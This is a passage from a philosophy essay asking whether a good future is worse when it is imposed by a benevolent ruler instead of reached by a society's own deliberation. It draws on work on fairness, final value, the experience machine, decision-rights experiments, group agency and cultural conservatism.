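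On this account, fairness is a good that other goods can outweigh. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving one person and saving five. He thinks tossing a coin would be the only fair way to decide, but that you should save the five without tossing it.

This could make the axiom empty, because anyone whose preferences violate it could remove the violation by describing the outcomes more finely. Broome's answer, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule prevents arbitrary redescription, but it means that we need an argument, independent of the redescription, that unfairness matters before we can count it as part of an outcome.

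Redescribing outcomes also creates a technical problem. Standard versions of expected utility theory require a ranking of every way of combining outcomes with states of the world. One such combination gives Ann the kidney "after a fair toss" whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is impossible because a toss she wins either way isn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but doubt that this alone settles how to redescribe them, or whether anyone can do it without contradiction.

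For the matched futures, it matters more whom the unfairness affects. Bob, who had no chance, is part of the outcome, but the people the ruler ignored lived before 2500. If the ruler treated them unfairly, that is bad and belongs in a full history of that society. But it doesn't obviously make the lives after 2500 worth less.

### Sen's garden chair

The economist Amartya Sen generalised the idea of including the procedure in the outcome. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he distinguishes between *culmination outcomes*, which are the final results alone, and *comprehensive outcomes*, which also include how the choice was made and who made it. Suppose you arrive at a garden party and see that one chair is much more comfortable than the others. You would be delighted if the host told you to sit in it. But if the host leaves the choice to you, you may take another chair, because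 you don't want to be a guest who grabs the best one.

You like sitting in the comfortable chair, but you avoid it when you could take it. These preferences look inconsistent if we describe the options only by who sits where. They make sense if we distinguish sitting there because the host insisted from sitting there because you rushed to it. Sen argues that somebody can care about how a choice comes about and still be maximising, as long as what they maximise includes the process.

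The matched futures have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes, so Sen's distinction lets us say without inconsistency that one history is better than the other. But his example is a fairly weak reason to think that one is better. The guest cares about her own manners, but a passer-by would probably say it makes no difference to the party whether she takes the best chair unprompted or at the host's insistence.

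The claim that a comprehensive outcome is better is also ambiguous. It could mean that the arguing was good while it happened, so the first society's history contains a good that the second's lacks, or that the arguing made the later centuries better. To separate the two readings, suppose that in the year 2500, asteroids are heading for both societies, and someone can save only one. The rescuer cannot change either past. So if the arguing was merely good while it happened, it gives no reason to save the first society instead of the second. Only someone who thinks that history raises the value of what comes later has such a reason.

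### Lincoln's pen

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen made a claim of this kind about original paintings and Princess Diana's dress. Kagan, in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, adds the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared slaves in the rebelling states free. The pen is no longer needed for that purpose, and destroying it now would not re-enslave anybody. Kagan suggests that the world would still be poorer without it, and that the pen has this value for its own sake because of what it once did. Similarly, Korsgaard says that people want a mink coat for its own sake, though nobody would care about coats if humans didn't get cold. If Kagan is right about the pen, a rescuer could have reason to save the society that argued its way to its constitution.

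Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, thinks these examples fail by their defenders' own standards. On Kagan's account, the pen has final value because it was useful, and it was useful because the thing it helped to bring about was good. The "because" relation is transitive, so the pen is valuable because something else is valuable. But philosophers usually contrast final value with value that a thing has only because something else is valuable. Tucker argues that the same goes for Princess Diana's dress, since it would not be worth what it is if Diana had been a villain.

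Tucker concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat have *sentimental value*. This is a real kind of value, and he doesn't think it's foolish to care about it, but it exists only for people who have the relevant feelings. Americans who admire Lincoln value his pen, but someone who had never heard of him would have no reason to. If a civilisation's constitution is valuable in this way, the constitution's history matters to the members who know and care about it, but doesn't make the future better from an impartial point of view.

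Tucker's argument may deny final value to too many things. Suppose you are glad that a friend has recovered from an illness. Many people would say that your gladness is good for its own sake, not merely because it is pleasant or useful. Yet it would not be good in that way if recovering from an illness weren't good. If Tucker's argument shows that the pen lacks final value, it seems to show the same about your gladness. A defender of Kagan could therefore reasonably reject the principle that final value can never depend on the value of something else.

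Tucker doesn't try to explain the value of wilderness that no human has touched, though he is confident that he could. His example, taken from the philosopher John O'Neill, is a forest. Its value depends on nobody having interfered with it, rather than on past usefulness or a connection with somebody admirable. For a defender of the process view, the forest may be a better model than the pen. On that model, the first of the matched futures would be more valuable because nobody forced it on the people, not because their two centuries of arguing were especially admirable. But an untouched forest is valuable partly because so few are left, and it isn't clear that we'd value one in the same way if the world were full of them.

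Valuing things for their history can also lead to an awkward conservatism. In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes questions the usual assumptions that such things are irreplaceable and that we must preserve them. Requiring people to preserve a constitution for its history would be rather self-defeating. A population that tried several constitutions and dropped most of them did not feel bound to preserve its earlier choices, and its descendants may want to drop the latest one too.

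### Consequentialising

If the outcome can include unfairness, the act of choosing and a pen's history, perhaps it can include everything a defender of process cares about. Philosophers call this *consequentialising*. They take a moral theory that forbids some acts whatever their results, and look for a ranking of outcomes on which the permitted acts are exactly the ones with the best outcomes. If the theory forbids lying, for example, outcomes that include the agent's lie rank lower. Jamie Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argue that this works for any plausible theory.

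Portmore consequentialises moral theories because many people find it hard to believe that bringing about the best available outcome could be wrong, but don't want to accept everything that utilitarianism recommends. A consequentialised theory lets them keep both opinions. It also helps anyone who has to compare process with welfare, because it puts both on one scale.

Counting a future's history as part of its contents doesn't turn process views into the outcome view, at least as this discussion has defined it. The matched futures would then have different contents, so the outcome view would no longer rule anything out. The original disagreement would become one about whether history belongs in the ranking.

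The rewriting also has trouble with constraints. Suppose that illegitimate seizures of power are bad in themselves, and each makes the world worse by 10 units. A general can prevent five equally bad seizures in other countries by illegitimately seizing power in one. If everything else is equal, the world is worse by 10 units if she does it and by 50 if she doesn't. Someone who treats legitimacy as a good to be maximised therefore has to say that she is required to seize power. Counting each seizure as a hundred times worse doesn't change this, since 1,000 is still less than 5,000.

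Nozick instead treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of rights. Course notes from Pomona College apply this to a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. On Nozick's view, the sheriff may not kill that person. He may save the others if he can do so without violating a constraint, but he isn't required to, so he doesn't face conflicting requirements. Likewise, the general may not seize power, even though there will be five seizures instead of one if she doesn't.

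Dreier consequentialises constraints by giving each agent a separate ranking. In the general's ranking, a seizure of her own might count as six times as bad as anybody else's. Seizing power is then 60 units bad and refraining is 50 units bad, so she should refrain. If she could prevent ten seizures, six times would not be enough. For an absolute constraint, her own seizure would have to rank as worse than any number of other people's. She might also be able to prevent five later seizures of her own by carrying out one now, so the ranking would have to depend on the time as well as the person. All of this is possible, and the resulting theory gives the same verdicts as the constraint.

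But it no longer answers the question about the matched futures, which was whether one is better than the other, full stop. It is worse in the general's ranking if she seizes power, and better in the ranking of a bystander in one of the other five countries. Neither is mistaken, and there is no further fact about which future is better. Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argues that a consequentialist theory has to use the same ranking for everybody. If he is right, some theories, including those with constraints like the general's, cannot be consequentialised.

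People who believe in constraints also face a problem, because if seizures of power are so terrible, it seems strange to forbid an act that would lead to fewer of them. The University of Virginia's lecture slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) approach this through cases of sacrificing one thing to save others. Most people would destroy one painting to save several, but most would refuse to kill one orphan to save several. Opinions are mixed on killing one zebra in a burning zoo to save five. A possible explanation is that persons, unlike paintings, have a moral status that makes it wrong to trade them off against each other.

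It is not obvious whether a country's control over its own affairs is more like the painting or the orphan. If it is valuable as an institution, then losing one country's to save five seems reasonable, though sad. If what matters is that the general would be overriding particular people who have a claim against her, they can object that they did not agree to lose their government for the sake of the other five. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer some support for a position in between, since they reject the assumption that we must always respond to something valuable by preferring or promoting it. One could therefore think that self-government has final value, and that the right response is to respect it where one finds it without trying to maximise how much of it there is.

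Suppose that by taking power, the benevolent ruler stopped five cruel rivals who were about to impose constitutions on five neighbouring societies. Someone who wants to maximise legitimacy has to say that he did his duty. Someone who believes in a constraint can say that he wronged the people he ruled, but it doesn't follow that the future he gave them is worth less.

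## What is lost if a good future is given rather than achieved?

Anyone who thinks that the benevolent ruler's people ended up with a lesser future might say that this is because they didn't make it. Many people admire someone who built up a business more than someone who inherited an equally profitable one, and it is tempting to think about societies in the same way. The argument from authorship runs:

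1. Achieving things and choosing things have final value for a person.
2. A civilisation can also achieve and choose, and its doing so has the same kind of value.
3. So a future that a civilisation made is better than the same future supplied to it.

A lot depends on the second premise. If achieving something is good only for the individuals who achieve it, then the two centuries of argument were good for the people who argued, but people born after 2500 achieved nothing by them. For the value to reach those later people, whatever did the achieving before 2500 must still exist afterwards, and the only obvious candidate is the civilisation itself.

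### The experience machine

The best-known argument for the first premise is Nozick's. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something matters besides how life feels from the inside. One reason he suggested was that we want to do things, not just experience doing them.

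This is only indirect evidence for the value of authorship, because the person in the tank also has false beliefs about nearly everything and never meets anyone. The ruler's people have real friends and write real novels, and lack only a hand in their constitution. Nozick's less famous "result machine" is closer to their situation. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced, such as a novel as good as the one you would have written. A benevolent ruler does roughly the same for a whole population. Nozick was most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us.

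Researchers have mostly asked people about Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students chose reality over the machine. Weijers suspects that much of this is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already tested that idea by reversing the case. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, then asked whether they wanted to leave. Some read that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and some read nothing about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results.

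Leaving the machine is also a change, so De Brigard's version may only reverse the bias. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking his students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the extra enjoyment could have decided the answer even for people who also valued reality, and repeated the Boris case online with both lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, describes two online tests in which people decided whether they themselves would plug in. In one, all their friends and relatives had already entered their own machines.

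| Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay out | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| Leave the machine for riches in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Advise Boris, who would enjoy the machine far more | 77 | 45% |
| Advise Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Enter a machine or stay out (2018) | 140 | 58% |
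| The same, with friends and family already in machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only his 13% figure, which comes from students for whom leaving the machine meant going to a prison cell. Giving that figure alone makes the effect of reversing the case look larger than it was.

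Status quo bias doesn't explain all of Weijers's results either. The share who favoured the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Boris's. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to having respondents decide for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last two changes were meant to reduce the bias. The 2018 tests also suggest that many people stay out of the machine because of other people. Most respondents would plug in if their families already had, although they would meet only simulated versions of them.

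Cosker-Rowland's version is the most useful for thinking about the matched futures, because it holds happiness equal. Only one of the 73 people who chose reality said that it made no difference which life Boris led. But a majority of 90% doesn't show that reality matters *much*, because a very slight preference is enough to decide between otherwise equal options. When Boris would have had much less enjoyment in reality, people split almost evenly. Most people may well value reality for its own sake, and many of them would still give it up for a much more enjoyable life.

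None of these surveys separates making something from living in the real world. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points out that users of Second Life, an online virtual world, find meaning in simulated experiences. People can also build things and make choices in a virtual world, so this is no objection to the value of authorship.

Status quo bias could also affect judgements about whole futures, because for people who already govern themselves, a future of their own making is the status quo. We can reverse this case too. Suppose you learned that a foreign power had secretly written your country's constitution, which has worked well for a century. You might be indignant, but you probably wouldn't want your country to spend two centuries debating before it adopted an identical one.

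### Achievement and the order of a life

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) explains why it might be good to do a thing yourself. She defines an achievement as a difficult process through which a person competently causes some product. Causing it competently means understanding well enough how your actions will bring it about. The product needn't be worth anything, so climbing a mountain is an achievement even if a cable car goes to the top. Bradford explains the value of achievements by perfectionism, the view that it is good to exercise characteristic human capacities to a high degree. She counts the will among these capacities, and difficult tasks exercise it most.

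This supports the first premise, but it has an odd result for the ruler. He worked out an entire constitution alone, which must have been extremely difficult, and he knew what he was doing. The people who argued for two centuries also worked hard, but it is much less clear that anybody competently caused the result. Constitutions often come out of compromises that no party wanted. Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, observed that nations stumble on institutions that result from human action but that nobody designed. So if achievements simply make the world better, the imposed constitution may be the more impressive achievement. A defender of authorship has to add that it matters *whose* achievement it is.

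J. David Velleman's essay *Well-Being and Time* (1991) offers a reason why the past might change the value of what comes later, at least within one life. He compares two lives that each contain ten years of unhappy marriage followed by contentment. In one, the person divorces and soon remarries happily. In the other, the couple stay together, and their troubles eventually lead to a happy marriage. Moment by moment, the two lives may contain the same amount of well-being. Velleman thinks the life with one marriage is better, because the bad years became the foundation of the good ones instead of being simply a loss.

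A sceptic can say that this life seems better only because we imagine the couple looking back with satisfaction. But if Velleman is right, and the same is true of civilisations, then the authorship argument has the premise it needs. The first population learned from its failed constitutions, so its later happiness gives those failures a point, while the other population's happiness is a windfall.

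However, Velleman's explanation requires a subject who can care about a life as a whole. He says that a cow can be well or badly off at a particular moment, but that its good and bad moments don't add up to a life that goes well or badly for it, because it has no conception of its life as extended in time. His argument therefore applies to a civilisation only if the civilisation can care about its existence as a whole, as a person can.

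### What people will pay to decide

The value that people place on choosing is easier to measure, because they will pay for it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to separate what people pay for the right to decide from what they pay for the better results they expect from deciding for themselves.

Their experiment pairs a "principal" with an "agent". One of them chooses between two projects and sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Whoever decides pays for the effort. The principal and agent prefer different projects. The principal starts with the right to decide but names a minimum effort, and if the agent's chosen effort is at least that high, the decision passes to the agent.

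In one of the games, the principal gets 180 points if her own project succeeds, 140 if the agent's project succeeds and 100 if whichever project they try fails. An effort of *e* costs *e*²/100 points. If she keeps control and chooses an effort of 40, she has a 40% chance of ending up with 164 points and a 60% chance of 84, or 116 on average. If she hands over to an agent who also chooses 40, she has a 40% chance of 140 and a 60% chance of 100, which is also 116 on average. So if she cared only about her average winnings, she would set the minimum effort she requires of the agent at 40. If she sets it at 60 instead, she hands over only when doing so is worth at least 124 points on average, which means she will give up as much as 8 points to stay in charge.

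She might have other reasons for this, such as a dislike of risk or concern about what the agent earns. So the experimenters later offer her two lotteries. One has the same chances and payoffs, for both people, as keeping control. The other has the same chances and payoffs as delegating to an agent who just meets her minimum. Nobody has a decision to make in either. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain payment that she would accept instead of playing it. Write these payments as *CE*(*L*<sub>c</sub>) for the control lottery and *CE*(*L*<sub>d</sub>) for the delegation lottery. The intrinsic value of the decision right is then

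$$IV = CE(L_d) - CE(L_c)$$

When a decision was at stake, the minimum she set implied that she found keeping control and delegating equally good. If she now values the delegation lottery more than the control lottery, being in control must have been worth the difference to her. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond any instrumental benefit.

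In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment with 210 participants. Some principals decided alone, and others decided in pairs who talked by online chat. The results for individuals closely matched the original ones, and on average pairs valued the decision right about as much as individuals did. But pairs who communicated well and agreed easily often put no significant value on deciding. Pairs in conflict valued it about twice as much as individuals did, and about five times as much as the harmonious pairs.

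Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs using their chats and a questionnaire after the experiment, rather than assigning some pairs to conflict, so conflict may be either a cause or a result of people clinging to control. In either case, the finding is awkward for a defender of authorship, because the pairs who were best at deciding together cared least about being the ones to decide.

Buffat and colleagues also regard the premium on control as a source of inefficiency, since an organisation should want good decisions whoever makes them. A defender of process could take the same numbers as a sign that control is worth having. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it measures how much people want to decide, and both sides agree that people want to.

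Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer looked for a similar effect in politics. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), which drew on interviews with more than 6,000 Swiss residents, they found that people reported greater well-being in cantons where citizens could more easily bring about a referendum. This might be because referendums lead to better policies, so Frey and Stutzer also compared citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same policies but mostly can't vote. The foreigners gained less, which Frey and Stutzer attributed to "procedural utility", the satisfaction people get from how decisions are made.

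The comparison isn't perfect, because politicians have more reason to please people who vote, so policies may suit citizens better. The main result is also fragile. David Dorn and colleagues (2008) used newer Swiss data and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language region. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker participation rights, and their residents may differ in other ways that affect how they answer questions about happiness.

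Even with perfect data, one can't simply deduce what is valuable from what people want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wealth, which most people value, though it doesn't follow that everyone should. It is more plausible to argue that the best explanation of why people want control is that control is valuable. But there are competing explanations. For example, people who keep control of their own affairs usually do better, so wanting control may be a useful habit that persists in laboratories where it no longer helps.

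Procedural utility also has the same limitation as Karni's model of fairness, since it depends on people knowing how a decision came about. All these studies concern people's own power to decide, so they don't measure how much people value decisions their great-grandparents made.

### Riedener on meaning and authenticity

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener gives a different reason to care about what one does oneself. He argues against the strong longtermist view that what we ought to do depends almost entirely on the very distant future. He thinks we have less reason to help people a million years from now than to help strangers alive today.

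One of Riedener's arguments is about meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila brings up the resulting child, Imani, alone and with great care. Imani has a very good life. At fifty she meets Egan, who says that her happiness gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener thinks Egan is wrong, and would still be wrong if he had influenced her life more. If Egan had once hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over, and had started the pub quarrel at which her future husband's parents met, his effect on her life would have been large but accidental.

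According to Riedener's *manifestation account*, promoting something good makes your life more meaningful to the extent that the good expresses who you are, including your values, talents and character. Djamila is like a sculptor and Egan like the sculptor's patron. Effort doesn't make up for a lack of this self-expression. Riedener says Egan's life would still seem much less meaningful than Djamila's even if he had spent eighteen years struggling through the wilderness to reach the sperm bank.

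The manifestation account explains fairly well what the ruler's subjects missed. The constitution expresses his values and talents rather than theirs. But in Riedener's example, the extra meaning belongs to Djamila, who did the shaping. Nothing in it suggests that Imani's life would have been worth less if she had gained the same virtues and friendships by luck. If the analogy holds, the people living under a constitution in 2600 are in Imani's position, and their lives are no worse for having institutions that somebody else shaped.

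The account also rather favours the ruler, since few people have ever left so much of themselves in anything, while most of the people who argued made only faint contributions. Riedener says that somebody who funds AI safety research today, and so helps bring about a marvellous life in a million years, is a tiny cog in a vast machine, because they can't foresee or control most of what happens in between. Someone who made speeches in 2310 about a constitution that others adopted in 2500 is in a milder version of the same position.

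Riedener's other argument is about authenticity. Leah teaches Zen in Melbourne, but she finds meditation tedious, doesn't really understand the philosophy and feels at home only in her dance classes. She acts in response to a value that she doesn't appreciate, and Riedener thinks this gives her some reason to do something else. He assumes that welfare consists of various objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that far-future lives will be radically unlike ours. People might be able to sense magnetic fields, for instance, and go to performances of "schmusic" in which magnets move around them. We can't appreciate goods like these, and mostly can't even imagine them, so if we devoted our lives to promoting them we would be rather like Leah. (He accepts that this argument fails if only pleasure matters, because we already know what is good about pleasure.)

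A defender of process could adapt the argument by saying that a ruler who imposes excellent institutions on people who can't see the point of them puts a whole population in Leah's position. That is a good reason to let people find their own way to new values, but only while they would otherwise fail to appreciate what they had been given. By 2500 the two populations appreciate their institutions equally, because they are living the same lives.

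Riedener argues that people can act in these ways out of concern for others, in reply to the objection that such choices are self-indulgent because meaning and authenticity seem trivial next to the welfare of trillions. He imagines Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools, who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating to reduce suffering on Chinese factory farms. She might stay in politics out of commitment to her fellow Eritreans rather than to make her own life more meaningful. Riedener still thinks we should spend much more on the distant future than we do now, but he objects to lives in which every other concern is only a tie-breaker.

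So his conclusion is about what people today have reason to do, and he grants that the longtermist option may do more good. He comes closest to the idea of collective authorship when he briefly remarks that the flourishing of humanity as a species might have a value that doesn't reduce to the welfare of individuals. He suggests that we could help to realise this value in a way that expresses who we are.

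### Can a civilisation be an author?

Some philosophers think a group can itself be an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use a puzzle about voting to argue for this view. Suppose a council of three has agreed to adopt a new constitution if and only if the old one is failing and the new one would do better.

| | Is the old one failing? | Would the new one do better? | Adopt it? |
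|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. To act on a consistent view, the council has to overrule a majority of its members on at least one question. If it follows the majority on the first two questions, it will adopt the constitution, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, and that a group organised well enough to keep its attitudes consistent and act on them is an agent.

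A parliament or a company may qualify as an agent. A civilisation probably doesn't, because it contains many groups that contradict one another and has no procedure for reaching a collective view. A state is a better candidate, but its constitution determines how it makes decisions, and the first population tried several constitutions and dropped most of them. The agent that finished the argument may therefore not be the one that began it.

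Even if there was a single agent throughout, its achievements might not have final value. Many companies are agents on List and Pettit's theory. If a company wins its customers by its own efforts instead of receiving them in a merger, that may be good for its staff, but few people would say it is good for the company's own sake. A company doesn't feel or care about anything the way a person does. Being an agent is therefore not enough to make a civilisation's authorship matter in itself. The civilisation would also have to differ from a company in some way that gives its achievements value.

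The alternative is to say that a civilisation's authorship belongs to its members. Each member could have full authorship rather than a tiny share, just as each of ten climbers who reach a summit together has climbed the whole mountain. But all ten climbers took part. During two centuries of constitutional argument, many people would have been busy with farms and children, and others would have taken part and lost. Those who voted against the final constitution lived under one that other people had chosen, as did the ruler's subjects.

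People can sometimes share a project with others who died long before. Builders started Cologne Cathedral in 1248, and work stopped in the sixteenth century. Builders resumed it in the nineteenth century, following a surviving medieval drawing of the west front, and finished in 1880. It seems fair to say that they and the medieval masons built the cathedral together. Sharing a project in this way requires only that later people knowingly take up an earlier plan, not that they all form a group mind. It is less clear that members of a population share a project if they kept changing the plan. Also, only people who did some of the building count as authors, and by 2500 both populations have a finished constitution.

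### Inheriting a world

If a future is worth less to people who didn't make it, then every future is worth less to nearly everyone in it, because nobody chooses the world they are born into. A child born in the first society in 2500 had no more say in its constitution than a child born in the second had in hers. In both cases, strangers decided it.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation can bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about nineteen years later, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire by then. Madison replied that this would cause chaos, and that people who leave a law in place can reasonably be said to consent to it.

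Madison's reply suggests a more modest idea of authorship, in which people make an inherited world their own by keeping or changing it. This fits what we think about individuals. Djamila taught Imani to care about the environment and encouraged her to play the accordion, but Imani's life is still her own, because she could have given up either. It fits some countries too. American occupation officials wrote the first draft of Japan's post-war constitution in 1946. The Japanese could amend it, argued about doing so for decades and didn't change a word in its first 75 years. It is now hard to see it as simply something other people gave them.

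Jefferson anticipated the point about consent. He said that a power to repeal laws is not as good as an expiry date, because the people who benefit from a law can obstruct its repeal even when most others want it gone. So a population is less the author of what it inherits when the inheritance is hard to change. Amending Japan's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum, which may partly explain why it has survived.

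Revision is probably the best answer to the problem of inheritance, but both populations in the matched futures can revise their institutions equally easily, so it makes them authors to the same degree. If the ruler had made his constitution impossible to amend, the people living under it would have a serious complaint, but the two populations would then no longer be living the same lives.

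## Do culture and institutions matter in themselves?

Most people had no part in making their country's language, festivals or parliament, yet they would be sorry to lose them, even in exchange for something better. If they are right to feel this way, there may be a reason to prefer a future that grows out of existing cultures, whoever shapes it.

Suppose that in 2400 a country can either keep developing its present culture or adopt an entirely new one, with a different language, religion, family life and form of government. People's lives would go somewhat better in the new culture. Philosophers have defended the value of culture in several ways, but not all of these defenses give the people of this country a reason to keep the culture they have.

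### Culture as a context of choice

Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), starts from individual freedom. To choose how to live, people need options, and they find most of these options in their own culture, along with ideas about what each is worth. For example, carrying a ball across a line counts as scoring a try only among people who play rugby. Kymlicka calls culture a "context of choice" and uses this idea to defend special rights for minorities, such as indigenous peoples, who could otherwise lose their culture through the majority's decisions.

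Kymlicka wants to protect the existence of a culture, not its character at a particular time. In the 1960s the Catholic Church lost control of schools and hospitals in French-speaking Quebec, and people there began to make very different choices about religion, work and family. He counts this as one culture changing, because its own members made the choices.

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz add that membership of a people gives a sense of security because it doesn't depend on achievement. A Dane doesn't have to achieve anything to be Danish. This is almost the opposite of the argument from authorship, in which a culture's value to its members depends on what they have done. Margalit and Raz's case for self-government is largely instrumental. They argue that a group's prosperity matters a great deal to its members, who are usually the best judges of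 what it requires.

A defender of the outcome view can accept that culture matters because it supplies options. The switch in 2400 would hurt only the people who grew up with the old culture, since it is hard to learn a new language and a new idea of a good career at sixty. Their great-grandchildren would have as many options as anyone else. So this argument supports making the change slowly, or letting older people opt out, but gives no reason to want life in 2500 to resemble life today.

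Jeremy Waldron doubts that people today need a culture of their own. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he describes someone living in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi, follows Ukrainian politics and practises Buddhist meditation. Each option needs some cultural background to give it meaning, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one. Waldron also objects to preserving cultures artificially, because this usually means picking a favourite version and insisting that it persist.

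Kymlicka replies that the San Franciscan still lives in one culture, that of English-speaking America, which has absorbed Verdi and Chinese food. He has a point, since the person presumably works, votes and goes to court in English. But if a culture can absorb so much and still count as the same one, it is hard to say when it has ended. If English-speaking America can absorb Buddhism, perhaps the country in 2400 can absorb most of the new culture a piece at a time. Waldron's cosmopolitan does need different cultures to borrow from, so he has a reason to regret everyone in the world adopting the same one.

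### Shared goods

Charles Taylor thinks that arguments from individual choice leave out part of what is good about a culture. In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), he compares culture with a dam that protects a valley. Nobody can build the dam for one household alone, but its benefit is still just the sum of the benefits to each household, and something else could have kept the houses dry. A culture, however, is part of the goods it makes possible. A joke that depends on a pun, for example, could not exist without the language. Taylor adds that some goods, such as friendship, exist only when the people involved share an understanding that they are good. He concludes that anyone who values such goods must also value the culture, and not merely as a means.

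Taylor may well be right that we can't divide these goods into one share for each person, but that doesn't show they are good apart from the people who enjoy them. We can't divide a duet between its singers either, yet it is unclear what would be good about it if no singer or listener got anything out of it. Shared goods can therefore count among a future's contents, as cooperation does on Frankena's list. The new culture would have its own puns and friendships, and Taylor's argument doesn't explain why people should prefer the ones they have.

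Taylor wants particular cultures to last. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he says that Kymlicka's argument helps people who already belong to a threatened culture, but doesn't justify measures to ensure its survival through indefinite future generations. Quebec's restrictions on who may send children to English-language schools are such a measure, because they help create future French speakers. Jürgen Habermas objected that a state can't conserve a culture the way it can conserve an endangered species. A culture survives because the people who grow up in it find it worth continuing, and guaranteeing its survival would take away their freedom to decide otherwise. His objection allows the people of 2400 to abandon their culture, but it doesn't allow a ruler to make that decision for them.

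### Cohen's conservatism

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, gives the most direct defence of a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks that someone who would always accept the better replacement cares only about the value in things and not about the things themselves. He also gives weight to our personal ties to things, and to the idea that we should accept some things as given. He doesn't think the bias always outweighs other considerations, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him declining to say how much weight it should have.

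*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the bias with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could later have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he should have kept the David. Similarly, the people of 2400 have some reason to keep their culture although the new one is better. If the new one is so much better that they should adopt it, they should still regret what they lose.

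But Pugh and colleagues think that history explains the example better than existence does. Suppose there was enough material for both statues, and Michelangelo has just finished the Eve when he thinks of a still better statue he could carve from it. Destroying the Eve seems much more acceptable than destroying the David. The Eve exists just as much as the David does, but nobody has had time to admire it. If they are right, an old constitution deserves more protection than one that came into force last week. This version of conservatism is less of a threat to people who rank outcomes, because, as *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out, they can treat historical significance as one source of final value. Tucker's doubts about Lincoln's pen then apply to old constitutions too.

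In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien tries to isolate the value of existing things by comparing two histories. In the first, a valuable object has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, the same object comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The object exists for an infinite time in both, but it is destroyed only in the first, so anyone with Cohen's attitude should prefer the second. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Quigley grants that some people have this preference, but doubts that it is strong enough to explain why nearly everyone is conservative about some things, since someone who thought the two histories equally good would not seem mad.

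Quigley's own explanation is that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of no great value, and losing them hurts. He defends this attachment by arguing that a person who is always ready to trade up, such as someone who would leave their spouse as soon as they met a slightly better match, will never be content. Attachment gives the people of 2400 a reason to keep their culture, but that reason fades once nobody remembers the culture.

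### Protecting things or protecting change

Cohen's view is a poor defence of a civilisation's right to shape its own future, because it protects existing things rather than the process by which people change them. Whenever the first population in the matched futures dropped a constitution that had any value, a follower of Cohen should regret its loss just as much as if a ruler had abolished it.

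The ruler's constitution also gains protection as soon as it exists. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, puts the bias into symbols. Let *x* be the value of what exists, *y* the value of a possible replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets for existing. People should make the replacement only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

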